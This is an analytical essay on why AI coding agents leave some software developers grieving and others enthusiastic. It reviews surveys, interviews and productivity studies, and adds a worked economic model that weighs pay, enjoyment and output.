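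He still grieved for the open web, which he thinks is under threat from AI companies that train on freely shared work and from the concentration of power over what people see online. He also grieved for web development, his field for more than three decades, as the jobs moved elsewhere. He does not miss writing code, so he separates grief for the craft from grief for its context (the ecosystem, economy and culture around it).

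Developers who miss being absorbed in their work or feeling that they wrote it are grieving for the craft, while ratfactor's estrangement is grief over the context. The other losses are harder to classify. Developers whose skills are devalued lose both pride and market value. The friendship that began with a correction to Pinafore came about through the craft but was not part of writing code. Lawson expresses both kinds of grief in his essay. Before he gets to the oil painting, he protests that AI companies consumed every blog post and piece of code he had written.

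Any test of Orchard's hypothesis should separate grief for the craft from grief for the context. Grief for the craft is some evidence of a craft motive, but a developer who has never enjoyed programming can still mourn the open web or fear for a salary. A researcher who counted every grieving developer as a lover of the craft would overestimate the size of that group.

Orchard also argues that grief for the context is easier to act on, since a person can learn new tools or push for the web they want, while telling someone who misses writing code to adapt does nothing about what they miss. This seems only half right, because one developer can do very little about the concentration of the web, and anyone who misses writing code can still do it by hand in their spare time.

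Brennan (2026) writes in *Why I Don't Have Fun With Claude Code* that he stops having fun making software whenever he uses the tool. He explains that people automate tasks they do not value. He uses a dishwasher because he only wants clean dishes, but he knits some things by hand because he enjoys knitting. To manage the loss, he now asks of each project whether he wants the result or wants to learn something by making it, and he uses agents only when he wants the result.

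Brennan's job makes this easier. He fixes customers' bugs in the Linux operating system, and much of what his employer pays for is a deep understanding of the code. The Conffab writer who replied to Højberg distinguishes systems engineering, where every line can affect speed or security, from product engineering, where code is a means of solving a user's problem. He has realized that he was only ever interested in product engineering. Developers who love code but work on products may have no employer willing to pay for the care they put into it.

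### Why these accounts cannot show how common the feelings are

People who write essays about grief feel strongly and write regularly, and readers are more likely to share an essay that expresses their own feelings. Lawson addresses his essay to readers in their forties. In the comments, some readers thanked him for putting their sadness into words, and others said that AI does not write better code than they do. A 23-year-old who writes compilers objected that older people aren't the only ones who hate AI in programming.

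Interviewers can look for a range of people, but with about twenty of them they cannot estimate a percentage. The finding that all ten engineers in the Danish firm felt their craft identity disrupted sounds close to universal. Imagine that the researchers had drawn those ten at random from all the world's developers. If the true share were 74%, the chance of ten out of ten would be

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

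or one in twenty, so even a random sample would leave room for a quarter of developers to feel nothing of the kind. And the sample was far from random. The participants volunteered, all worked for one employer, and had a median of 20 years in the industry. The interviewers asked directly about their concerns and about how it felt to answer for code they had not written. One relevant passage in a 50-minute conversation was enough to put a person in the count, whether the feeling was a passing regret or a daily misery. The researchers were also studying costs, which they define as adverse experiences, so their total has no column for pleasure.

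The same caution applies to reports from inside the industry. LeadDev's *Engineers grieve a job that no longer exists* (2026) tells managers that engineers are resigning over identity rather than workload. Some surely are, but knowing how many would require asking a large number of engineers why they resigned, including those who left for better pay.

Interviews are better at showing that a developer can use agents heavily and grieve at the same time, because one clear case is enough. The engineer at the Danish firm who described the change in his identity most fully is such a case, since he was also among those who had gone furthest in using agents. LeadDev likewise reports that the "craftsmen" who struggle most are early adopters.

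### What developers say they have gained

In Anthropic's interviews, engineers who shared a workplace and the same tools expressed both grief and excitement. One, after 25 years of programming, said it was the end of an era and that feeling competent was a core part of his professional satisfaction. Another found prompting Claude all day much less fun than putting on music and building something himself. A third missed the "zen flow state" of restructuring code but would gladly give it up because he got so much more done. A fourth had expected to be scared or bored by now but was excited.

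Much of the excitement was about work that would otherwise have stayed undone. Respondents estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. They mentioned interactive dashboards, small tools that speed up another task, and experiments that would have taken too long by hand. Anthropic also used software to sort records of its employees' Claude Code sessions, and found that 8.6% of the tasks fixed "papercuts", minor annoyances that teams usually put off. Some engineers said they procrastinated less because starting a task now took much less energy. Frade's app and Orchard's news feed reader are the same kind of gain outside an office.

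Developers can also now do work they did not know how to do before. Back-end engineers at Anthropic built interfaces, and researchers made their own visualizations. One engineer said he could now work on parts of a system he would have been scared to touch. Orosz mentions the same ability in his essay on grief as a sign of what he is losing. An AI that writes well in a programming language he barely knows lets him do more, but it also lets a beginner do much of what took him years to learn.

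Even developers who grieve over AI automation welcome the relief from drudgery. Brennan is happy to hand over boilerplate, the repetitive code that many programs need, because he learns little from writing it. People at Anthropic said that, on average, 44% of their Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks they would not have enjoyed. This implies that more than half consisted of tasks they would have enjoyed or at least not minded. Several still kept some work for themselves. One said that the more excited he was about a task, the less likely he was to use Claude for it.

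The last gain is being able to build alone. The architect with a developer in his back pocket no longer had to wait for a colleague to make his prototype. Another participant in the Danish study said architects were enthusiastic because they didn't have "a developer saying no to them". This gives architects more freedom, but it also removes the conversation in which a developer explains why an idea won't work. Lawson's reader described the same change as a loss, writing that people who build alone never meet.

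Anthropic concludes that whether people embrace AI or mourn hands-on coding seems to depend on which parts of the work they find most meaningful. Orchard proposed something similar three months later. But Anthropic did not measure what its engineers found meaningful before they used AI, so it can't tell whether the tools changed their motives. For example, the engineer who had expected to be scared or bored said he used to think that he really enjoyed writing code, and had since realized that he enjoyed what he got out of it. He may always have had that motive, or he may have come to value results because they were what the new work offered.

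The interviews may well also lean towards enthusiasm, because the respondents worked for the company that makes Claude and did not answer anonymously. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded, and acknowledges that people with strong views were probably more likely to respond. The respondents were using the models of mid-2025, and most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Both the gains and the losses may be larger for developers who can now delegate far more.

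### Do the gains amount to leverage?

Excited developers say above all that they build more, which is the goal of the leverage motive. An economist quoted by MIT Sloan says people report doing in minutes what used to take a day. Such impressions can be wrong. Anthropic itself cites work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up.

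Demirer and colleagues tested the claim with records of what developers produced. They matched each GitHub user who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active user from the same calendar week a year earlier, because by the time of adoption many apparent non-users were privately using AI. They then compared how the two developers' activity changed. For people who had adopted completion and both kinds of agent, the increases shrank at each step towards a finished program:

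| Measure | Output after adoption, as a multiple of what it would have been |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

So a developer who judges by the amount of code produced will feel about seventeen times as productive, while one who counts releases will feel a much smaller gain. Anthropic's figures fall in between. When its engineers adopted Claude Code, merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67%, close to the 65% rise that Demirer and colleagues attribute to such agents. Anthropic's staff estimated that they were 50% more productive overall.

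Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by how poorly AI output substitutes for human effort at the later steps, such as reviewing a change or preparing a release. Economists measure this with an elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace the other and zero when neither is any use without more of the other. The estimate here is 0.25, which is low. For a simplified example, take a single step at which AI output *x* and human effort *h* matter equally and both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula gives a final output of

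*y* = (½*x*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *h* stays at 1, *y* rises to about 1.24 when *x* reaches 2.8 and never passes 1.26, however large *x* gets. Better agents could raise this limit by taking over more of the later steps or by writing code that needs less review.

Thirty percent more releases is still a considerable gain, and it may understate the leverage. GitHub's records do not show how many hours people worked, so if someone released the same amount in half the time, her leverage would have doubled but the figures would not show it. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use. The figure could also overstate the leverage, because the researchers could judge quality only indirectly, and a release that adds little counts as much as one that adds a lot.

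Releases of new apps have increased since the middle of 2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, mildly in Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But the total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't gone up in any of the four, and a growing share of them fail to find even a modest audience. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. This is discouraging for a developer who hoped that agents would help her reach more users.

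But many of the developers who describe these gains wanted something smaller. Orchard is as satisfied as ever when something he thought up works, such as his news feed reader. A tool with one user wouldn't noticeably increase app downloads and might never appear among the releases.

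## How can the same tool leave one developer better off and another worse off?

Orchard's feed reader is worth something to him even if nobody else installs it. A developer who would have liked to write it by hand might get the same program from the same agent and feel worse for it. Two ideas help explain both reactions. Self-determination theory, from psychology, accounts for what makes work satisfying, and the economic idea of compensating differentials offers a way to weigh that satisfaction against pay.

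### Three needs that a job can meet

According to *Self-Determination Theory in Work Organizations* (Deci, Olafsen and Ryan, 2017), all employees have three basic psychological needs. They need to feel that they act by their own choice (autonomy), do things well (competence) and are connected to other people (relatedness). Work that meets these needs promotes autonomous motivation, which includes doing something because it is rewarding in itself (intrinsic motivation) and doing a dull task because one fully shares its purpose. Controlled motivation comes from pressure, either from other people or from one's own guilt.

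The library's developer may find checking an agent's fix tedious but still do it willingly, because she wants borrowers to get their reminders on time. A colleague may do the same check only because his manager counts merged pull requests. Neither enjoys checking, but the theory predicts that the colleague will fare worse.

In *Intrinsic Need Satisfaction*, Baard, Deci and Ryan (2004) tested the theory in two workplaces. Employees who felt that their jobs met the three needs tended to get better performance ratings and to be better adjusted psychologically. They also tended to have managers who supported their autonomy. The direction of cause is less certain, since a good rating could make someone feel competent.

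An agent can help meet each need or make it harder to meet. The Danish architect who no longer has to wait for a developer gains autonomy, while an engineer whose employer insists on agents loses some. A back-end engineer who builds his first interface with an agent may feel more capable, or may credit the agent with the skill. Sarma (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they could not do before. About 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12% described new kinds of work, such as directing agents. The question asked about gains, so the answers provide little evidence about losses, but Sarma warns that developers can become "hollow orchestrators" who approve work they can no longer judge or find meaning in.

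### What people give up for work they like

A compensating differential is the extra pay that makes people accept a less pleasant job, or the pay they give up for a more pleasant one. It is hard to observe because the most able people can often get both high pay and pleasant work, so pleasant jobs may appear to pay more in a simple comparison between workers.

Stern ran into this problem in his study of biologists, *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). Some firms let their researchers publish discoveries and continue their own projects, while others do not. When Stern compared offers across different people, jobs that allowed this did not pay less. Many scientists receive several offers before accepting one, so he then compared the offers each person received. His main sample had 164 offers to 66 biologists finishing their first research posts after a doctorate. Among the offers to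 any one person, those with more scientific freedom tended to come with lower salaries. The result held when he left out offers from universities.

Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a lecture at MIT, sets out the reasoning behind Stern's test. The salary that a firm offers a scientist is

*w* = *γβ*₀ + *γ*(*φβ*ₛ − *α*ₛ)*S*

where *S* is 1 if the firm allows science and 0 if it does not, and *γ* is the scientist's ability. *β*₀ is what ability produces without science, *β*ₛ is the extra that science adds, and *φ* is the share of that extra which goes to the scientist. *α*ₛ is how much the scientist values doing science. Scientific freedom lowers the salary only if *α*ₛ is larger than *φβ*ₛ, meaning that the scientist's taste for science outweighs her share of the profit from it.

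The same reasoning could apply to writing code by hand, and Williams asks in the lecture whether programmers might be another case. If it does, a developer who loves writing code would accept a lower salary from an employer who lets her do it, unless her handwritten code is valuable enough to raise her pay. Brennan's handwritten code may be that valuable in his Linux job.

Stern's method assumes that each person's offers were equally serious and that science-friendly jobs had no other attractions, such as better colleagues. Sixty-six biologists are also a small group for drawing conclusions about other professions. But *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) shows how widely such tastes can vary within one profession. It surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for jobs. Some would have refused to give up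 publishing at almost any salary. Over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would have given it up without extra pay. People who cared about recognition from their peers wanted more pay in exchange for giving it up, while people who cared about money would have accepted less.

This variation affects who gets compensated. If a firm can fill its jobs with people who don't mind giving up publishing, it has no reason to pay extra to those who do. Similarly, if an employer can hire enough developers who are happy to direct agents, it doesn't need to offer a raise to those who miss writing code.

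### A worked example

A simple model puts pay, enjoyment and results on one scale. Let a developer's weekly welfare be

*U* = *w* + Σ *hᵢeᵢ* + *vF*

where *w* is weekly pay, *hᵢ* is the hours she spends on task *i*, and *eᵢ* is how much she enjoys an hour of it, in dollars. *F* is the number of features she finishes and *v* is what finishing one is worth to her personally, apart from her salary. An hour she enjoys at +$10 is one she would give up $10 to keep. An hour at −$10 is one she would pay $10 to avoid.

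The numbers in this example are invented. Two developers each earn $2,000 and finish two features a week. Their employer then introduces an agent, which moves 20 hours of each developer's week from coding to checking and raises each one's output to four features. Developer A values an hour of coding at +$10, an hour of checking at −$10 and a finished feature at $50. Developer B likes both tasks equally and values a finished feature at $100.

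A loses $200 of enjoyment by coding less and another $200 by spending those hours checking instead, but she gains $100 from the two extra features. B loses nothing from the change of task and gains $200.

The agent may also make their jobs less secure. If it adds a 5% chance each year of 26 weeks without pay, the average cost is 0.05 × 26 × $2,000 = $2,600 a year, or $50 a week.

| Weekly change | Developer A | Developer B |
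|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of checking in place of coding | −$400 | $0 |
| Two more features | +$100 | +$200 |
| Subtotal | −$300 | +$200 |
| Added risk of losing the job | −$50 | −$50 |
| Total | −$350 | +$150 |

A would need a raise of $350 a week, or 17.5%, to be no worse off. (The exact figure is nearer 18%, because a higher salary also makes the unpaid weeks more costly.) B could take a small pay cut and still be better off. But their employer would see two equally productive people who had both doubled their output.

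The three motives appear in different parts of the formula. The craft motive is the gap between the enjoyment of coding and the enjoyment of checking, the leverage motive is the value of a feature, and the income motive is pay and the risk of losing it. A developer who cared only about income would lose $50 a week, which would give her a reason to worry but not to grieve for the craft or be excited about features.

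B's gain depends heavily on how many more features he finishes. Releases rose by 30% in Demirer and colleagues' data. If features rose by only that much, from 2 to 2.6, B would gain $60 a week, and the risk to his job would cancel almost all of it. A would be $420 worse off.

The model also assumes that a feature is worth the same whoever writes it. If A takes less pride in agent-written software and values each feature at $20, her four new features are worth $80 to her, less than the $100 she got from the two she wrote herself. Doubling her output would then add to her loss. An average also understates the harm of losing a job for someone with no savings, because half a year without pay is much more than 26 times as bad as one bad week.

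The model also leaves out other people. It has no term for lost conversations with colleagues, although relatedness is one of the three needs. It also assumes a fixed working week. A might welcome the agent if she could do her old amount of work in less time and go home early, but few employers are likely to introduce one for that purpose.

### Tastes can change

The model's largest omission is that enjoyment can change. Suppose A gradually comes to like directing agents. Ignoring the risk to her job, she breaks even once an hour of checking is worth +$5 to her, half as much as an hour of coding. So she could always prefer coding and still end up no worse off. But she may lose a lot while she adjusts. If her $300 weekly loss shrank steadily to zero over 18 months, the shorter end of Orchard's own adjustment period, it would total about $11,700.

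Some developers report that their motives change. Chang, Guizani and Johnson (2025), in *Why Do We Code?*, interviewed 15 people who had studied software engineering and worked in it. Some enjoyed working on a problem, while others enjoyed having solved it. Eleven said their motives had shifted over time to include personal and career goals. One said he had become more interested in entrepreneurship than in software engineering, and now saw engineering as a way to pursue it. The interviewees came from the researchers' own networks and described their pasts from memory, but their accounts suggest that a developer's motives may not be settled at the start of a career.

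Enjoyment can also change within weeks, as *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) found among 43 students at the University of Victoria. In teams of four or five, they spent a semester designing and building a web application for a course that encouraged them to use AI. Nearly half had no web development experience. Some came to rely on AI until they were stuck with code they could not understand, and they described shame, frustration and disconnection from their work. In the researchers' interpretation, based on self-determination theory, deadlines the students could not control undermined their autonomy, and working beside an AI that seemed to know more than they did undermined their sense of competence.

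Others recovered. One team accepted whatever the AI produced until its project failed badly just before the first deadline. They then spent three hours watching videos about the project's framework, and afterwards used AI much more sparingly. The teachers relaxed the deadlines and added a lecture and a lab on working with AI, and one student said the lighter workload gave them time to do research instead of just asking AI. Another student got better at managing AI and reported "wanting to write more of the code by my own hands". A third student still relied heavily on AI but felt more in control after learning to give it smaller problems.

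These students had the same kinds of tools before and after, but their knowledge, the time they had and the way they divided the work changed. This supports the idea that reactions depend partly on the situation, although students in one course may be a poor guide to developers with 20 years in the job. The study also shows that a survey can miss such distress. In multiple-choice questions after each phase, almost all the students said that AI had helped them reach their goals or save time. They expressed shame and disconnection only in group discussions and written answers.

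Personality may limit how far tastes can change. In *Human-AI Programming Role Optimization*, a dissertation that drew on experiments with 200 people, Valovy (2025) matched programmers' roles to their personalities. This raised intrinsic motivation by an average of 23% among professionals and by as much as 65% among undergraduates. His five personality types include the outgoing, agreeable "Orchestrator" and the more anxious, reserved "Craftsperson", and he found that the best way of working with AI differed between types. If personality does limit tastes, training may help A tolerate checking without ever making her enjoy it as much as someone with a different temperament would.

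### Does AI make unaided work less enjoyable?

Using AI might also change how a person feels about the work that remains. Wu, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025). Their summary, *Research*, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, describes four studies with more than 3,500 participants. Participants did ordinary office tasks, such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did a second without it, while others did both unaided (Braun, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, 2025).

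AI improved the first piece of work, making performance reviews, for example, longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone. But when people who had used AI moved on to the task without it, their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% across the studies and their boredom rose by 20%. Both measures stayed about the same for people who worked without AI throughout. An 11% fall would lower an average rating of 5 on a seven-point scale to about 4.5, which is noticeable but far milder than grief.

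Lost autonomy can't be the whole explanation. Participants felt less in control while they worked with ChatGPT, but their sense of control returned on the second task, when their motivation fell. Wu and colleagues suggest that AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the stimulating ones, and that working alone then feels dull by contrast. If so, a developer who delegates the routine code and saves the interesting parts for herself could enjoy those parts less. The researchers recommend starting the day with demanding solo work and moving to AI later. The engineer at the Danish firm who codes by hand each morning already does this, though he does it to keep his skills.

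These experiments used short writing tasks, and none followed people for months or tested programmers. Programmers may care more about code than most people care about a Facebook post, so the effect could be larger for developers who love coding and smaller for those who never did.

Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on what people use AI for. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, and 191 of them, chosen at random, had an AI that would give them the answer if they asked. When they later had to work alone, those who had used AI did worse and gave up more readily. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping a problem was a sign that they did not want to try. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic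 and wrote an essay about it. Students with access to AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, said they enjoyed learning more, and scored higher on unaided tests. A week later, the gain in scores remained for those who had used AI as a tutor but had faded for those who had it write for them.

The two findings about enjoyment are compatible because Contractor and Reyes asked about learning with AI, while Wu and colleagues measured how people felt about a different task they then did without it. A developer could enjoy an agent's help with an unfamiliar language and then find it tedious to code without the agent.

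The people who are best at a task may lose the most when they hand it over. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* compares ways of dividing writing between people and AI, and warns that a passive role in the early creative stage can reduce satisfaction and quality. Stronger writers may suffer more from being left out. This pattern fits Mali and colleagues' survey, in which experienced programmers reported a larger drop with AI than newer ones did.

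### Would developers choose AI over a raise?

If some developers gain as much from AI as B does, they should be willing to give up pay for it, much as Stern's biologists gave up pay for science. Hale (2026), in *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI*, reported on 1 December that many would choose unlimited AI access over a 10% raise in 2027. "Shockingly high" could mean a quarter of developers or three quarters, and a sponsor that sells AI tools would have an interest in reporting a large number. Without the percentage, sample, sponsor and exact question, we can't tell from the headline how common the preference is.

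Even a well-run survey of this kind would show only whether a developer values AI more or less than the raise. In the worked example, a 10% raise is worth $200 a week, exactly what B gains from the agent before counting the risk to his job, so he would have no preference. A developer who valued features slightly more would choose AI, which would show that it was worth at least $200 a week to her, but not how much more. Choosing the raise wouldn't show whether a developer gains or loses from the agent. A, who loses $300 a week from it, would take the raise, but so would someone who values the agent at $150 a week.

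The answer also depends on what happens to developers who turn AI down. If they lose it altogether, a developer whose colleagues all use agents may choose access because she fears falling behind and losing her job. Her motive would be income, but she would look like an enthusiast in the survey. If those who decline keep the access they already have, the choice measures only how much developers value removing the limits on that access.

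Those limits are becoming more important. AI companies charge for tokens, the small units of text that their models process, and agents use many of them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes two companies where spending on tokens rose about tenfold in six months. At another company, with more than 10,000 employees, the internal coding tool defaults to a cheaper model, and developers who prefer a stronger one have to select it each time they start the tool. The consultancy Gartner (2026) forecasts that AI coding will cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028. If that is right, unlimited access could cost an employer ten times as much as the raise. That access might be worth less to the developer, who may be able to use it only for the employer's projects.

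Finally, survey respondents do not have to give up any money, so a developer can use her answer to tell her employer that she wants better tools. Stern's biologists had real job offers, and choosing a lower salary would have reduced their income. A more informative survey would state what happens without the access and vary the raise, from perhaps 2% to 30%, to find where each person switches. Employers could learn even more by offering the choice for real and honouring it.

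## Do motives predict what developers think of AI?

A developer who would take a raise over unlimited AI access might love writing code by hand, need the money, or find agents useless for her kind of work. To separate these reasons, researchers have to measure what people want from their work and check whether it predicts what they think of AI. The largest study that comes close to doing this asked each developer about several tasks, so it can also help show whether motives depend on the person or the situation.

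### What 860 developers said about 20 tasks

For *AI Where It Matters* (2025), Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues emailed a survey to 8,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers in July 2025 and received 1,193 responses. They kept 860 after removing incomplete and careless responses and those from 24 people who had no experience with AI tools.

The survey split a developer's job into 20 tasks, ranging from coding and debugging to mentoring and customer support. Respondents chose the two or three groups of tasks closest to their own work and rated each task in those groups on four five-point scales:

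- value: how much the task matters to the project and to their own goals
- identity alignment: how far it matches their interests, their expertise and their idea of who they are professionally
- accountability: how responsible they feel for the result
- demand: how much mental effort it takes

They also rated their openness to AI for each task (how much help they want) and their use of it (how often they turn to it). The analysis covers 10,449 task ratings, about 12 per person.

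The researchers used a mixed-effects regression. Like any regression, it estimates how an outcome, such as openness, changes with one factor while the others stay the same. It also accounts for how answers tend to be similar when they come from the same person or concern the same task. Without this adjustment, 12 ratings from one enthusiast would count as much as one rating each from 12 enthusiasts.

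The results are standardized coefficients, which measure every scale in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. The coefficient for identity alignment and openness is −0.09, so when a task scores one standard deviation higher on identity alignment than an otherwise identical task, developers tend to be 0.09 standard deviations less open to AI help with it. If a standard deviation were one point on both scales, a task at the top of the identity scale, four points above the bottom, would score 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 points lower on openness than a task at the bottom. An effect this small shows up in thousands of ratings but would be hard to notice in a conversation with one developer.

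| Factor | Openness to AI | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Identity alignment | −0.09 | 0.15 |
| Accountability | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Demand | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Experience in software engineering | no clear effect | −0.09 |
| Experience with AI | 0.19 | 0.41 |

Of the four task ratings, only identity alignment is associated with less openness to AI, yet developers use AI more for the tasks they identify with. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that developers protect their ownership of this work while using AI to get better at it. A simpler explanation is that people spend more time on work they identify with, so they have more chances to use AI for it. Either way, how often someone uses AI for a task is a poor guide to how much help they want with it.

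Experience with AI has the largest coefficient in both columns, but these coefficients are hard to interpret. People gain this experience by using AI, so predicting use from experience (0.41) is close to predicting it from past use. The coefficient for openness (0.19) doesn't show whether the experience or the openness came first.

### Coding and documentation

Similar shares of developers found coding (77%) and documentation (79%) demanding, and large majorities thought both were valuable (98% and 85%). But 97% identified with coding, the highest figure for any task, and only 31% identified with documentation, the lowest.

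Identity alignment doesn't fully explain where developers want AI's help. If it did, they would want AI to write their documentation and stay away from their code, but they wanted help with both. They mainly saw documentation as a chore to hand off, while the help they wanted with coding depended on the code. One respondent wanted AI to generate the repetitive parts, "which I know how to write, but I don't want to write". Another wrote, "I do not want AI to handle writing code for me." The same developer could give both answers at different times, because "coding" includes boilerplate as well as the parts people enjoy.

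The 97% is also a sign that identity alignment measures the craft motive only roughly. A developer can identify with coding because she loves it, is good at it, or trained for it. Orchard doesn't miss writing code, but he could truthfully agree that programming matches his interests and expertise. Because nearly everyone agrees, the question barely distinguishes people who love writing code from people who love the result.

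Some of the work developers identify with involves no code. Seventy percent identified with mentoring, and respondents resisted AI there mainly because they saw mentoring as a relationship between people.

### Do people who love coding differ from their colleagues?

The −0.09 comes mainly from comparing tasks rated by the same person, because each person rated about a dozen tasks and the regression adjusts for how open that person is to AI overall. Suppose the library's developer and a colleague both identify with coding but not with documentation, and both want less AI help with coding than with documentation. Their ratings alone would produce a negative coefficient, even though neither loves code more than the other. Testing Orchard's hypothesis requires comparing people, to see whether developers who care more than their colleagues about writing code are warier of AI.

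An earlier survey by Sergeyuk and colleagues comes closer to this. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, cite it for the finding that developers delegate what they enjoy least. According to Mali and colleagues, who describe it more fully, the survey asked 481 programmers about five activities. The programmers most enjoyed implementing new features and were least willing to delegate that. They least enjoyed writing tests and documentation, and most wanted to delegate those.

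Sergeyuk and colleagues also looked at each of the five activities separately. In all five, people who enjoyed the activity more were less willing to delegate it, and the relationship was statistically significant in four. The pattern across activities might only mean that AI was better at writing tests than at building features, but that difference can't explain a pattern among people considering the same activity. These results are the best evidence so far that enjoying the work itself makes people want to keep it.

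This evidence has limits. People who are bad at writing tests may both dislike it and want help with it because they are bad at it. Wanting to keep one activity is also not an opinion of AI as a whole. Even Brennan, who has no fun coding with agents, has them write his boilerplate.

Managers may also misjudge which activities developers enjoy. Mali and colleagues cite another study in which developers found fixing bugs more satisfying than their work in general, and wanted to stay involved when tools automated the repairs. An employer who introduced an agent to spare them this work could be taking away something they liked.

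### How much developers let AI decide

The Microsoft survey also asked developers to describe in their own words where they did and did not want AI. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) analyzed such answers from 448 developers. The numbers of invitations, responses and exclusions exactly match those in *AI Where It Matters*, so the paper almost certainly uses the same survey and is not an independent replication. The researchers dropped another 412 people who had written nothing of substance, so the sample probably overrepresents people with strong views.

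Three language models sorted the answers by a fixed set of rules, and the majority decided. Two researchers who sorted a sample by hand agreed closely with the models. There were five levels:

1. AI has no part in the task.
2. AI makes suggestions, and the developer does the work.
3. AI does the work, but nothing takes effect until the developer approves it.
4. AI decides and acts unless the developer stops it.
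5. AI decides and acts with little or no human involvement.

The median answer was level 3, and 26% of answers were higher. Identity alignment was again associated with more reluctance. For each standard deviation of identity alignment, the odds of accepting a higher level were about 12% lower (coefficient −0.13; e^−0.13 ≈ 0.88). This coefficient is not comparable with the earlier −0.09 because this model estimates effects on odds. Experience with AI raised the odds by about 30%, and risk tolerance raised them by about 39%. Seniority had no clear effect.

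Identity alignment mattered most clearly at the step from level 3 to level 4, where the developer's approval becomes optional. Each standard deviation increase in identity alignment lowered the odds of going beyond that step by 22%, which would reduce a 26% share of answers to about 22%. At the step from level 2 to level 3, where AI begins to produce the work itself, the effect was smaller and could have been chance. This counts slightly against the idea that developers mainly mourn the act of writing, since it suggests that those who identify with a task object to losing the decisions at least as much as to losing the writing. But the two estimates overlap too much to say that they differ.

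The kind of task had larger effects. Compared with development work, the odds of accepting more autonomy were 58% lower for design and planning, and 67% lower for a group of tasks that included mentoring, learning and communication. The odds were 67% higher for testing, code review and security.

Yet the task types, the four ratings and the developers' traits together explained only about 7% of the variation in the answers. Adding a personal baseline for each developer to the model raised the figure to 49%. Some developers therefore accept more autonomy than others across their answers, for reasons the survey mostly did not measure.

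Motives could be among those reasons, and this is the best hint in the Microsoft data that the person matters as well as the situation. But the reasons could equally include a strict manager, a fragile product or one bad week with an agent. The figure probably also exaggerates how consistent people are, because the models extracted only three or four answers per developer, often from the same few sentences. One gloomy paragraph could therefore count several times.

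### Amplified, destabilized or diminished

A 2026 survey of tech workers appears to give a much stronger result. Segal and Rachitsky found that most respondents had mixed feelings about AI, and also asked how working with it had changed how they saw themselves as professionals.

| Answer | What it meant | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified | able to do more, and better | 49.0% |
| Redefined | role changing, for neither clear good nor ill | 27.4% |
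| Destabilized | less sure where they stand or what is really theirs | 13.9% |
| Diminished | less essential or less valuable | 5.0% |
| Unchanged | | 3.2% |

In a regression with the survey's other variables, this answer was the strongest predictor of optimism about one's career, with a standardized coefficient of 0.39. The coefficient was 0.60 for willingness to recommend one's field to a newcomer. Segal and Rachitsky say the answer predicted more than role, seniority and company size combined.

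They also compared the average optimism of amplified and diminished workers and found a gap of about 1.55 standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen amplified worker would be more optimistic than a randomly chosen diminished one about 86% of the time. Segal and Rachitsky point out that the gap is nearly three times founders' advantage in the same survey. But a large gap is to be expected, because the comparison is between the two ends of a scale and leaves out everyone who answered "redefined".

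The more serious problem is that feeling less valuable at work may partly be another measure of pessimism about one's career, since somebody who feels less valuable already has a reason to be pessimistic. A person's general mood or a recent bad review could also shift both answers in the same direction. Segal and Rachitsky could check this by surveying the same people again a year later to see whether, among those who started out equally optimistic, the ones who felt less valuable lost more optimism.

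Even if the result survived that check, it would not be about motives, because the question covers what AI has done to people, not what they wanted from their work beforehand. "Amplified" sounds like the answer of someone who wanted leverage and got it, but the Anthropic engineer who missed his flow state while getting far more done could honestly choose it too. "Destabilized" combines doubt about one's position, which may be a worry about income, with doubt about what is really one's own, which is closer to the loss of authorship.

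The shares among developers alone could also be quite different, because designers and researchers reported the most anxiety about AI and founders were the happiest.

In Segal and Rachitsky's survey, only 19% felt destabilized or diminished, and more people than that saw the change in their role as neither good nor bad. These figures don't fit well with their description of a workforce splitting into two halves, one amplified by AI and the other shaken by it. A second analysis grouped respondents by the emotions they had ticked, producing four types that Lenny's Newsletter calls the Energized, the Conflicted, the Disoriented and the Resentful. These may be useful descriptions, but such grouping methods usually produce groups even when people differ only gradually.

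### Builders, shippers and coasters

Some writers sort engineers by what they like about the job, which is closer to Orchard's idea. The speaker in Conffab's *Craft in the Time of Agents* distinguishes engineers who enjoy figuring things out from those who enjoy results, and suggests this helps explain why some feel grief and others feel they have a superpower.

In *The impact of AI on software engineers in 2026*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, Orosz and Nilsson (2026) found three types among more than 900 readers who answered their survey: builders, shippers and coasters. Shippers, who thrive on getting things to users quickly, were by far the most enthusiastic about AI, as the leverage motive would predict.

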